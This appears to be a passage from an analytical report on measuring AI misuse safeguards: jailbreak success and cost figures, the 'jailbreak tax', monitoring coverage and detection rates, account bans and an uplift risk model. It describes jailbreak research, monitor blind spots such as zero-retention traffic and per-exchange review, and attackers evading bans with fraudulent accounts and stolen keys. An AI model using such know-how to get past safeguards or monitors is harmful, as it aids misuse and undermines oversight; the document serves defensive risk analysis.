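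At very low success rates, false alarms are the bigger problem. A judge that wrongly flags 2.3% of failed attacks would report a 2.3% success rate for a model that never gave harmful help. Gray Swan's single-attempt success rates on chemical and biological requests are between 1.4% and 3.3% for the two GPT-6.2 models. Its judge may be much more accurate than FAR.AI's, but differences this small between rates mean little without the judge's error rate.

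The judge's miss rate for well-defended models is also unknown, because the hand-labelled sample contained no real jailbreaks of those models. Of its 600 answers, 200 came from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and none of those 200 was a real jailbreak.

### Whether a jailbroken answer is still useful

A model that has stopped refusing may still give worse answers than it otherwise would. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure this without having to grade bomb instructions. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, then jailbroke the models and marked the results. They report the success rate, which is the share of questions that get any answer instead of a refusal, separately from the loss of quality:

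jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of questions right, but when jailbroken gets only 45% of the ones it answers right. The tax is then 50%. If the jailbreak also fails to get an answer to a fifth of the questions, the attacker gets 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, of the model's normal usefulness.

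Nikolić and colleagues tried eight jailbreaks, mostly on versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Some got past the refusals nearly every time but cut accuracy in mathematics by as much as 92%, while others had almost no effect on accuracy. Since the best attacks restored nearly all of the original performance, the loss came from the attacks and not from any damage the refusal training had done to the underlying ability.

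This gave defenders some hope that stronger safeguards, by forcing attackers into more elaborate jailbreaks, might make the answers worse even when the attacks worked. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested the idea on newer models and found that the jailbreak tax shrinks as models become more capable. Working at Anthropic, they ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real products. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%.

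These averages cover all 28 jailbreaks, but a real attacker would choose the best available. One candidate is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that AISI made public in February 2026. It reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it got past Anthropic's filters 92 to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The next-best jailbreak evaded the filters 84% of the time on two of the three protected models and reduced the model's capability by 10 to 14%. Multiplying the evasion rate by the remaining capability gives a rough measure of what the attacker gets. This is at least 87% for Boundary Point Jailbreaking and about 72 to 76% for the next-best jailbreak.

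The tax may persist on longer tasks. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, it averaged 12.0% across all models on the questions that depended most on recall and 21.8% on those that needed the most reasoning. In a preliminary experiment with a version of Opus 4.6 on an agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. The evidence for a negligible tax comes from exam questions, so it's weaker for long practical work such as a cyberattack.

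Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the tax when they argue that a model is safe to release. Similarly, C, the exposure scalar's term for remaining capability, should be close to 1 for someone with a good jailbreak and a factual question. The preliminary result suggests a value nearer 0.6 for agent tasks, but that is a single measurement with an average set of jailbreaks, and the best jailbreak might preserve more capability.

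### Expert hours

If jailbroken answers keep most of their value, much of a safeguard's protection must come from the effort needed to bypass it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) measures this effort as the time an expert red-teamer takes to find a universal jailbreak. AISI tested two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. Finding a jailbreak took 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than 7 hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. The red-teamer could use an already public attack on the earlier model but needed a new one for the later model. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by then.

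Protection varied just as much between types of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies says that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. An analyst therefore needs a separate robustness figure for each type of request, just as a property model needs a separate vulnerability estimate for each peril. Protection also differs between companies, with some recent models taking the team about 30 minutes to break and others about 5 hours.

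The analyst also cannot estimate robustness from how advanced a model is. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a science exam, with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and found an R² of 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work each company put into its defences. Someone therefore has to test each model, whereas a catastrophe modeller can often infer a house's building-code level from the year it was built.

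Attack time is "a pretty rough metric", as Davies says. The 10-minute figure leaves out the time spent inventing the public attack. If someone published the 7-hour attack, the next person might need only minutes to use it, until the company fixed the weakness. The figures also depend on the skill and tools of one team. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than 7 hours, but it has not measured how much longer.

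Developers sometimes report total testing time instead. The title of Anthropic's 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers, the company's filters against dangerous requests and answers, refers to "thousands of hours of red teaming". This figure isn't comparable with AISI's 7 hours, which is the time one successful attack took. A company can raise its total by inviting more testers, even if they all fail, without making the safeguard any stronger. A large total also doesn't rule out a later break. Anthropic published an improved version of the filters in 2026, and that year Zhu and colleagues used Boundary Point Jailbreaking to get past the ones the company was then running.

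### FAR.AI's test

Timm and colleagues measured effort in dollars. In July 2026 they ran the same 1,500 attacks on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, then their companies' flagship models. Each attack combined known jailbreak components, most of them adapted from public sources. A computer chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer picked the other 500.

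The requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions whose content was dangerous in itself, and half were simpler questions with an obviously harmful purpose.

Testing every combination on every request would have taken too many runs, so each candidate had to pass three rounds in each domain. It first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests, then on at least half of another 24, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. The first round uses only 8 requests but separates strong candidates from weak ones fairly well. A candidate with a true success rate of 75% has a 97% chance of passing it, while one with a true success rate of 20% has a 6% chance.

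The test left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The results therefore show how well each model resists ready-made attacks, the kind a casual attacker is most likely to use.

### The dollar metric, factor by factor

Timm and colleagues use the results to estimate what an attacker with their tools would spend before finding one universal jailbreak. Their formula has four factors:

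cost = price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried × correction for duplicates

They calculate the price per query from the text each query used and the company's published prices.

The number of queries per candidate jailbreak depends on an assumed strategy, in which the attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. A candidate that passes gets 103 queries in total, enough to distinguish with reasonable confidence between a jailbreak that works 85% of the time and one that works 75% of the time. If a share *s* of candidates pass the first check, the average is 8 + 95*s* queries per candidate.

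The number of candidates an attacker tries depends on how common good jailbreaks are. If one in 50 candidates would pass both checks, the attacker tries about 50 on average. Timm and colleagues weight each candidate by its chance of passing, rather than simply counting successes, and they mark down candidates with middling success rates.

The correction for duplicates raises the cost when the successful jailbreaks are variations on one idea.

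As an invented example, suppose a query costs 2 cents, a tenth of candidates pass the first check, one candidate in 50 is universal, and the duplicate correction is 1.5. Each candidate then takes 17.5 queries on average, so the cost is $0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5, or about $26. An attacker who skipped the first check and ran all 103 queries on every candidate would pay about $155.

The duplicate correction is questionable. Timm and colleagues argue that ten versions of one idea amount to a single weakness, which is harder to find than ten separate ones. That makes sense for an attacker who explores one idea at a time, but their formula describes an attacker who draws candidates at random, and who would find one of ten near-copies as quickly as one of ten unrelated jailbreaks.

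The estimates combine measured success rates and prices with the assumed strategy:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
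| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Biology is the only domain in which all four models resisted the jailbreaks, which fits AISI's finding that companies defend it best. When Timm and colleagues sent the requests without a jailbreak, Google's service blocked 97 to 100% of the biological ones before they reached Gemini, compared with at most 3% in any other domain. The judge's high miss rate in biology may also have hidden some successful jailbreaks.

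The dollar amounts depend heavily on the assumed strategy. Without the first check, the median across the five domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini. The models ranked in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

Expertise affects the effort needed to break a safeguard even more. Of the 500 combinations that the red-teamer picked, 385 (77%) were universal in at least one domain against Grok and 231 (46%) against Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random combinations. Someone with that expertise would need to try only one or two combinations against Grok and about two against Gemini.

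The metric counts only spending on queries, not the attacker's time, the work of building the tools or the cost of replacing banned accounts. At a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, AISI's 7 hours of expert work would cost $700. That is about a twentieth of $14,200, although AISI attacked a different model and could adapt its attacks along the way.

### The average cost of a jailbreak

Press coverage of the test is likely to use two other numbers, the average costs per universal jailbreak of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues calculated these by dividing the money they spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It found 63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini, so they spent about $3,700 and $5,000 in total.

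The averages and the estimates can differ widely. FAR.AI's announcement of the results, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an average of $24 for Grok in cyber and calls it the model's weakest domain. The table of estimates lists $206 for Grok in cyber, the highest of the model's four finite figures. In a purely random search the two measures should be close, because if one candidate in 50 works, each success takes about 50 candidates' worth of queries, whether the attacker stops after the first or continues. The gap presumably comes from the estimate's adjustments, which mark down less reliable jailbreaks and correct for duplicates. An analyst can reasonably use either measure but shouldn't compare one model's average with another's estimate.

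The announcement also overstates one result by saying that the $58 attack on Grok "pulled harmful information across every domain we tested". The technical report counts any jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and it reports none for Grok 4.5 in biology.

### When nobody breaks the safeguard

Twelve of the 20 estimates in the table are listed as "over $14,200". These estimates are right-censored, meaning that evaluators stopped testing before the safeguard broke and could report only a lower bound.

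If a share *p* of all possible candidates were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,500 random tries would be (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.2%, so with 95% confidence, at most about one candidate in 500 is universal. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Strictly, only the 1,000 random candidates count, which gives a limit of 0.3%.

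A limit on the success rate leads to a minimum cost. If at most one candidate in 500 works, an attacker should expect to pay for at least 500. Suppose FAR.AI had tested 3,000 candidates and still found nothing. The limit on the success rate would halve and the minimum cost would double to about $28,400, although the safeguards would be exactly the same. The figure of $14,200 therefore reflects how much testing FAR.AI did. It also appears for Grok in biology and for Claude Fable 5 in every domain, which doesn't mean that their defences are equally strong. (The published formula uses each model's own price per query, so it doesn't fully explain why the minimum is identical for all four.)

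The testers gave up on breaking Claude Fable 5's safeguard at $14,200, so the true cost of breaking it could be $15,000 or $15 million. Entering $14,200 into a risk model as that cost assumes that the safeguard fails exactly where the testers stopped. Analysts should instead use the figure as a minimum and show how the risk changes across a range of higher values.

The minimum also applies only to the kind of attack FAR.AI tested, and a different kind might succeed for less. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, either. Yet Zhu and colleagues used an adaptive attack to get past Anthropic's filters on three other Claude models at least 92% of the time. The results don't contradict each other, because the model versions and criteria for success differ, but the contrast shows that withstanding ready-made attacks is weak evidence that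 a safeguard will withstand adaptive ones.

There is even less evidence for the November 2026 models. Gray Swan's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon are success rates, and SecureBio tested how often GPT-6.2 Astra refused. Neither set of results shows how many hours or dollars it takes to evade the safeguards.

### Open-weight models

An attacker can remove an open-weight model's trained refusals instead of looking for a jailbreak, and AISI says basic techniques do this cheaply. The developer also can't repair a weakness in copies people have already downloaded.

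The safeguards on some open-weight models are easy to break even without changing the weights. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and found that low-skill attackers succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every domain. A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged. Timm and colleagues later used a jailbroken copy of the same model to help write the harmful requests for their own test.

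This matters more as open-weight models catch up with closed ones. In cyber tests, AISI found that the open-weight models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. A strong safeguard on a closed model may therefore prevent misuse of a given capability for only a limited time. AISI still sees value in the delay because it gives defenders time to prepare.

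A more durable approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns the capability. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked in open-weight protein models and left other abilities largely intact, but that it was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" (further training by someone who has the weights).

Evaluators should measure an open-weight safeguard by how much data, computing time and expertise it takes to restore the dangerous capability, starting from the weights, and not by its attack success rate. Only the first attacker needs these resources, because anyone can copy the retrained model.

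## Measuring monitoring coverage, detection and response

The attack tests in the previous section let the attacker fail as often as necessary. On a hosted AI service, though, every failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice the attacker and close the account. The protection this adds depends on several quantities that people often group together as "monitoring".

### Four quantities

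Monitoring coverage (*c*) is the share of relevant use that a monitor examines. The detection rate (*d*) is the share of examined misuse that the monitor recognises. The time to act is the delay before the company responds. The effect of acting is the harm that the response prevents, which may be small if the user already has the answer or can quickly open a new account. A company could truthfully report that it monitors every conversation even if it recognises only a tenth of the misuse and takes a month to respond.

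The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM)* (2025), a standard for describing how security controls reduce losses, makes similar distinctions. It divides detection into visibility (the chance that the necessary evidence exists), monitoring (the time between reviews of that evidence) and recognition (the chance of telling harmful activity from normal activity). If any one of them fails, so does detection. Visibility also depends on the scope being measured. A camera at one of a building's four entrances gives 100% visibility of that entrance but 25% visibility across all four. An AI company's coverage figure likewise means little unless the company says whether it is a share of requests, accounts or products.

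The FAIR Institute rates every control on its capability, coverage and reliability. Capability is how well the control can do its job, which for a monitor corresponds to its detection rate in a test. Reliability is how consistently the control works when needed, which a single test can't measure. *5 Key Insights from FAIR-CAM on Analyzing Effectiveness of Cybersecurity Controls* combines a control's intended and degraded performance into one figure. For example, a monitor that detects 12% of misuse when it works properly, but 4% during the quarter of the year when it is faulty, has an average detection rate of 10%.

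*Control Physiology* (2026) presents a simulation based on FAIR-CAM and reports that the model had until then "remained theoretical". FAIR-CAM is useful for deciding what to measure, but it isn't evidence that any particular control works.

### The chance of catching a user in time

Suppose a project takes *n* harmful requests, and the monitor has the same independent chance of catching each one. The chance that it catches at least one is

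1 − (1 − c × d)ⁿ

This is the formula for repeated jailbreak attempts with the roles reversed, because now the attacker has to be lucky every time.

Suppose a monitor examines 80% of requests and recognises 10% of the misuse among them. It then has an 8% chance of catching any given harmful request. It has a 22% chance of catching a user who needs 3 such requests and a 98.5% chance of catching one who needs 50. Even a weak monitor can therefore be a serious obstacle to a long project, but someone who needs only a few answers will probably get them unnoticed. The exposure scalar's term for undetected misuse should vary with the length of the project. In this example, it would be 78% for the 3-request project and 1.5% for the 50-request one.

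Failed attempts also count towards *n*. In the previous section's invented example, an attacker sent about 875 queries to find one universal jailbreak. A monitor with an 8% chance of catching each query would almost certainly catch that attacker, but it would be much less likely to catch someone who got the finished jailbreak from a friend and used it three times.

The formula also holds only if the company acts at once. If the user can send *k* more requests before the company closes the account, the exponent falls from *n* to *n* − *k*. A delay of ten requests lowers the chance of stopping the 50-request project only slightly, to 96.4%, but lowers the chance of stopping the 3-request project to zero.

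Blocking a request also doesn't necessarily stop the user. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes an AI lab that sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

### Blind spots and exempt traffic

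The independence assumption matters most for long projects. The table uses the same averages, 80% coverage and 10% detection, but varies how the gaps are distributed. All values are invented for illustration.

| Where the gaps fall | 3 requests | 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| At random across requests | 22% | 98.5% |
| One user in five is exempt from monitoring | 22% | 80% |
| The monitor recognises every request it examines from one project in ten, and none from the others | 10% | 10% |

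In the last row, 47 extra requests make almost no difference. Monitoring can miss a whole project in this way because each request looks harmless. Anthropic found a China-based studio that had used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which exchanged about 2.36 million messages with users in two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary roleplay app, and the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". A monitor that judged each exchange separately would have had a detection rate close to zero, however many messages the studio sent.

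Companies try to close this gap by combining evidence. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says its automated systems also look for unsafe patterns across conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard, "safety context," that combines safety signals from different conversations. With such a monitor, the chance of detection could rise faster than the formula predicts, because the twentieth request may be suspicious only alongside the other nineteen.

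Zero data retention contracts limit this approach. Under these contracts, which OpenAI offers to eligible business customers, the company doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing them, and its staff cannot review them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) acknowledged that the safety systems compatible with this arrangement judged each interaction individually. For these customers, coverage can be 100% for an immediate filter and zero for human review of the conversation, so an analyst needs a separate value of *c* for each kind of monitor.

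OpenAI is trying to narrow the exemption with a system called Private Safety Processing. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* that the system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text, and that OpenAI was testing it with early customers. OpenAI's developer documentation now lists the system as an option with extra technical requirements, and the company reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention. Anthropic instead requires logs, which gives its investigators more evidence but reduces customers' privacy.

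Exempt traffic matters more than its volume suggests, because people who want to hide misuse have a reason to choose it. If half of all misusers used the exempt fifth of the service, the chance of catching a 50-request project would fall from 80% to about 50%. Anthropic reports one case in which a platform serving virologists in countries where Claude is unavailable sent their requests through a zero-retention service to hide the content. Coverage should therefore mean the share of misuse that is monitored, although a company can directly measure only the share of traffic that is monitored.

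Public descriptions of coverage are often too vague to use in the formula. OpenAI says that for GPT-5.6 "certain conversations are scanned" so that it can block unsafe answers in real time, but gives no percentage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra is more precise, stating that a monitor covers all external use in which the model operates tools. However, this monitor looks for misbehavior by the model itself, so an analyst can't use 100% as the coverage for misuse by users.

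### False alarms

A company could catch more misuse by making its monitor more sensitive, but it would also flag more innocent people. Because serious misuse is rare, even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real cases.

Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to people attempting serious misuse. Its monitor flags 90% of those accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That gives 90 real cases and 9,999 false alarms, or about 111 false alarms per real case. At ten minutes per account, human reviewers would need about 1,700 hours to check every flagged account. If misuse were ten times rarer, the same monitor would produce about 1,110 false alarms per real case.

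A second monitor that re-examines the flagged accounts can reduce false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, reviewers receive 81 real cases and about 100 false ones. That workload is manageable, but the two monitors together catch 81% of misusers instead of 90%. A risk model should use the detection rate for the whole process, counting as missed any cases that reviewers dismiss by mistake or never reach.

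Reviewers often can't tell whether a flagged user is dangerous. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The proportion of harmless research is presumably higher among the general public, whom Anthropic has less reason to watch. In another case, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team developing software for attack drones, and eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

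The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. A mistaken ban can cut a business off from a tool it relies on, so a company needs strong evidence before imposing one. Weaker evidence can justify a milder response. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A scientist flagged by mistake loses some help but keeps the account. An attacker also keeps the account, so a risk model should give this response less credit than a ban.

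### What misuse disclosures can and can't measure

Developers' reports of banned accounts give some idea of how monitoring works in practice, but the detection rate can't be calculated from them without knowing the total number of malicious accounts, including those that nobody noticed. For example, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of its bans in that period.

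A company could estimate its detection rate by having testers carry out realistic misuse projects on ordinary-looking accounts and counting how many its monitors catch. It could also compare its monitors' results with outside tips. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists outside partners and public sources among the ways the company finds misuse. For instance, Anthropic first identified a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group. If outsiders reported 20 operations and the company's monitors had already flagged 12, the estimated detection rate would be roughly 60%. This estimate would be biased towards operations visible from outside, but it would include some that the monitors missed.

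The disclosures say more about time. These are some of the durations that Anthropic reports:

| Case | Reported duration |
|---|---|
| Criminals using a customer's stolen API key (the credential that gives software access to the model) | About three weeks |
| A hacktivist working entirely on stolen keys | One month |
| A researcher planning bird flu experiments from an unsupported country | Several weeks and thousands of messages |
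| The virologists' platform, after its ban | Back within days |

The first three durations show how long the activity lasted, not how long Anthropic took to act after noticing it. In the platform's case, the response took at most 31 days, because Anthropic's filter blocked a request about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible in May 2026, and the company finished its investigation and banned the accounts that same month. Anthropic chose its cases because they were the most notable, so none of these figures estimates the typical time.

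Whether a response is fast enough depends on the attack. The FAIR Institute compares the defender's delays with a loss event's velocity, which it defines as the time from the start of the event to its maximum loss. One intrusion in Anthropic's report went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban three weeks later might protect the next victim, but it would be too late for that one. The same delay could still leave time to interrupt a biological project lasting many months.

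### Turning bans into time

A ban rarely removes an attacker for good, so its effect is easier to express as a delay. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure the delay. It describes a hypothetical AI developer that tests account bans separately from its other safeguards.

In the main test, red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests. When the system would have banned a tester, it notifies them and adds a time penalty to their score, so they still have a reason to avoid detection, as a real attacker would. It doesn't ban them because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, which makes the results less stable.

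The size of the penalty comes from a separate ban test. A different red team tries to get past the developer's identity checks and regain access, and the developer records how long this takes. The developer needs to run this test only once per set of identity checks. The result is used to estimate the total time an attacker would need, which can be an input to a risk model.

Monitoring and identity checks depend on each other. With the 8% chance of detection used earlier, a 50-request project triggers four flags on average. Suppose each flag leads immediately to a ban, and the jailbreaking takes 20 hours. If a new account requires only an email address and 15 minutes, the bans add one hour. If it requires a convincing false identity that takes ten hours to arrange, they add 40 hours, bringing the total to 60. For a 3-request project, with an average of 0.24 flags, the same identity check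 adds only 2.4 hours on average.

These hours are invented. Clymer and colleagues report no measured hours because their developer is hypothetical. That developer also suspends and warns users before banning them, so four flags would probably lead to fewer than four bans.

A red team can't legally steal an identity or buy a hacked account, so Clymer and colleagues suggest using expert judgement for illegal methods. That judgement may be the most important part of the estimate. Their safety case concerns novices with less than $30,000, but many of the attackers in Anthropic's report relied on illegal access. Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of copying Claude's abilities on a large scale, used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Another ban barely delays an attacker with spare accounts ready, although the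 accounts still cost money.

Resellers further complicate the calculation. Anthropic found one account relaying requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Banning the account interrupts all of them, but each can move to another reseller without passing an identity check. A customer can also spread one project across several accounts, so no single account shows the whole pattern.

Identity checks can fail in two ways. Sometimes the check accepts the wrong person. One Russian-speaking group sent victims to a copy of a service's verification page, let them complete the genuine check, and took over the verified session. In other cases the check correctly identifies a customer, but an attacker then uses that customer's credentials. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report rotated between stolen API keys to blend in with their owners' traffic. Because the keys belonged to real customers, stricter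 checks on new customers would not have stopped this.

Checking everyone is also expensive and intrusive, so a company may check only suspicious accounts. Anthropic says it can require identity verification when it detects signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. This spares most customers the check, but a check triggered by a monitor never reaches the users the monitor misses, so an analyst should not count it as a separate safeguard against them.

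## Converting the cost of evasion into a shifted risk curve

An attacker who needs 60 hours to get past a safeguard may give up, or may treat those hours as a small delay in a year-long project. To turn evasion time into a change in risk, an analyst also needs to know how long attackers will keep trying. Clymer and colleagues combine evasion time and attacker persistence in an "uplift model", which uses the hours that red-teamers needed, including any added by bans, to estimate the harm that an AI service adds each year. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a short introduction to the work, presents the model as one of several possible ways to link test results to decisions about releasing an AI system.

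### The uplift model

The model covers one route to harm at a time, such as a novice trying to make a dangerous pathogen. It assumes that the chance of success depends on how long the attacker works. If p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after *t* days, the yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a success, and f(t) is the distribution of time attackers will spend. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The full expression is the usual product of attempts, success rate and damage, with the success rate now calculated from attackers' time.

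The success curve has three versions: p_none for a world without the AI service, p_pre for the service with no safeguards, and p_post for the service with them. The uplift is the risk calculated with p_post minus the risk calculated with p_none. The safeguards enter through one equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

*Q* is the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per day without safeguards, so *r*/*Q* is the number of days needed to make *r* requests. *E*(*r*) is the total time the attacker spends evading safeguards to get those requests answered. Suppose an attacker could make 50 requests in 10 days without safeguards, and evasion adds 20 days. The attacker then has the same chance of success on day 30 as they would have had on day 10 without safeguards. Safeguards move every point on the risk curve to a later time without changing its height.

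Most of the inputs come from judgement:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year, damage per success, time attackers will invest | Elicited from experts on the threat |
| Success curve without AI | Elicited from experts on the threat |
| Success curve with an unprotected model, and requests per day | Elicited, with the help of capability tests |
| Evasion time | Measured by a red team, then extrapolated |

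To measure evasion time, evaluators give each red-teamer a set of harmful requests and plot the number fulfilled against the hours spent. They grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). They combine the individual curves into a distribution because some people break safeguards much faster than others.

The paper's printed equation for risk without AI uses p_pre, but its own definitions require p_none, so an implementation of the model needs to make that substitution. With the printed version, uplift would be the risk with the protected service minus the risk with the unprotected one, which is negative for any safeguard that works.

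### A worked example

Every value in this example is invented. The time attackers are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 working days, so half of them give up within 42 days and about 5% continue past 180. With an unprotected model, the chance of success by day *t* is 1 − exp(−t/6000), or about 1% after 60 days. Averaged over all attackers, an attempt has a 0.99% chance of success.

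Now suppose the attacker must spend *E* days finding a universal jailbreak and can then use it freely. The whole curve moves *E* days later, and the risk is multiplied by exp(−E/60), the share of attackers still working after *E* days. In an exponential distribution, those who remain have as much time left on average as newcomers, so their chance of success from then on is the same as if there were no safeguard.

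| One-off evasion cost | Share of risk remaining |
|---|---|
| 7 hours | 0.99 |
| 60 working days | 0.37 |
| 252 working days | 0.015 |

The first row uses the time AISI measured for an expert to break a well-defended model, converted to eight-hour days. It makes almost no difference to a 60-day project. The last row corresponds to the 1.5% target that Anterola and colleagues derived, which would require a safeguard that takes each attacker about a working year to evade.

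These results depend heavily on the most patient attackers. Suppose 90% of attackers have a mean budget of 20 days and 10% have a mean of 420 days. The overall mean is still 60 days, but a safeguard that takes 60 days to evade leaves 61% of the risk instead of 37%, because most of the risk comes from the patient minority, whom a 60-day delay hardly affects. Reducing the remaining risk to 1.5% would take a delay of about 1,600 days. Experts asked only for the average time that attackers will invest would give the same answer in both cases, so they must be asked about the most persistent attackers.

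Costs measured in dollars need to be converted to time. Timm and colleagues reported a minimum of $14,200 for models they could not break. If a day of the attacker's time is worth $400, an invented figure, then $14,200 is equivalent to 35.5 days, which would leave 55% of the risk. Because $14,200 is a right-censored estimate, 55% is an upper limit on the remaining risk, and the true share could be far lower. The conversion also assumes that the attacker has to work for the money. The novices in Clymer and colleagues' safety case have up to $30,000, and one who pays $14,200 from savings loses no time.

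### Costs paid once and costs paid per request

Some safeguards add time to every request. In the same invented example, suppose the attacker makes 5 harmful requests per day of progress, and each takes half a day of evasion. Each day of progress then takes another 2.5 days of evasion, so the project takes 3.5 times as long. The success curve becomes 1 − exp(−t/21,000), and the risk falls to 0.29 of its original level.

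The two kinds of cost affect different attackers:

| Time the attacker will spend | Risk remaining after a one-off cost of 60 days | Risk remaining with half a day per request |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0% | 29% |
| 100 days | 40% | 29% |
| 250 days | 76% | 29% |

A one-off delay stops impatient attackers completely but gives little protection against patient ones. A per-request delay slows all attackers in the same proportion. It also remains more effective when attackers' patience varies. For the mixed group of 20-day and 420-day attackers, a delay of half a day per request leaves only about 30% of the risk. The per-request delay is also mathematically closer to a building code, because it multiplies every time on the curve by 3.5, just as moving from pre-code to high-code multiplies every ground acceleration by about 2.5.

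A developer that fixes jailbreaks quickly can force attackers to keep finding new ones. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case retrains its model and filters every 24 hours on any jailbreaks it has discovered. Suppose an attacker needs 7 hours to find a jailbreak, gets one day's requests out of it, and then has to find another. Each day of progress then takes 1.875 days, and the remaining risk falls from 0.99 to 0.54. If each jailbreak lasts for ten days of progress, the remaining risk is 0.92. The same 7-hour result can therefore mean almost no protection or nearly halve the risk, depending on how long a jailbreak survives. The 0.54 and 0.92 figures assume that the developer notices each jailbreak and that the next one is no easier to find.

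The number of requests per day, *Q*, matters as much as the time spent on evasion per request. Clymer and colleagues advise choosing an upper bound for *Q* to keep the safety case cautious. That makes sense when deciding how many answers a red-teamer may collect between fixes. In the equation above, however, each request adds evasion time, so a higher *Q* lowers the estimated risk and the cautious choice is a low value. At half a day of evasion per request, 50% of the risk remains if an attacker makes 2 requests per day of progress, 29% at 5 requests, and 8% at 23.

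The last of those rates can be roughly estimated from data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that novices working in a laboratory with AI help sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Filters would presumably let many of those prompts through, so fewer would need a jailbreak.

### The risk that remains without AI

Some attackers would succeed without the AI service. If the no-AI curve in the example is 1 − exp(−t/60,000), progress is ten times slower than with an unprotected model, and an attempt has a 0.10% chance of success instead of 0.99%. No safeguard on the AI service can reduce the overall chance of success below 0.10%.

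Applied literally, the shift equation can break through it. A one-off cost of 252 days gives a success rate of 0.015%, well below the no-AI rate, as if the service had made attackers less capable than they were before it existed. In practice they would ignore the AI and work without it. A simple correction is to use whichever curve is higher at each point in time, which assumes that attackers choose the better route for the time they have. With an invented 10 attempts a year and $1 billion of damage per success, the corrected results are:

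| Condition | Total risk per year | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI service | $10.0 million | none |
| AI without safeguards | $99.0 million | $89.0 million |
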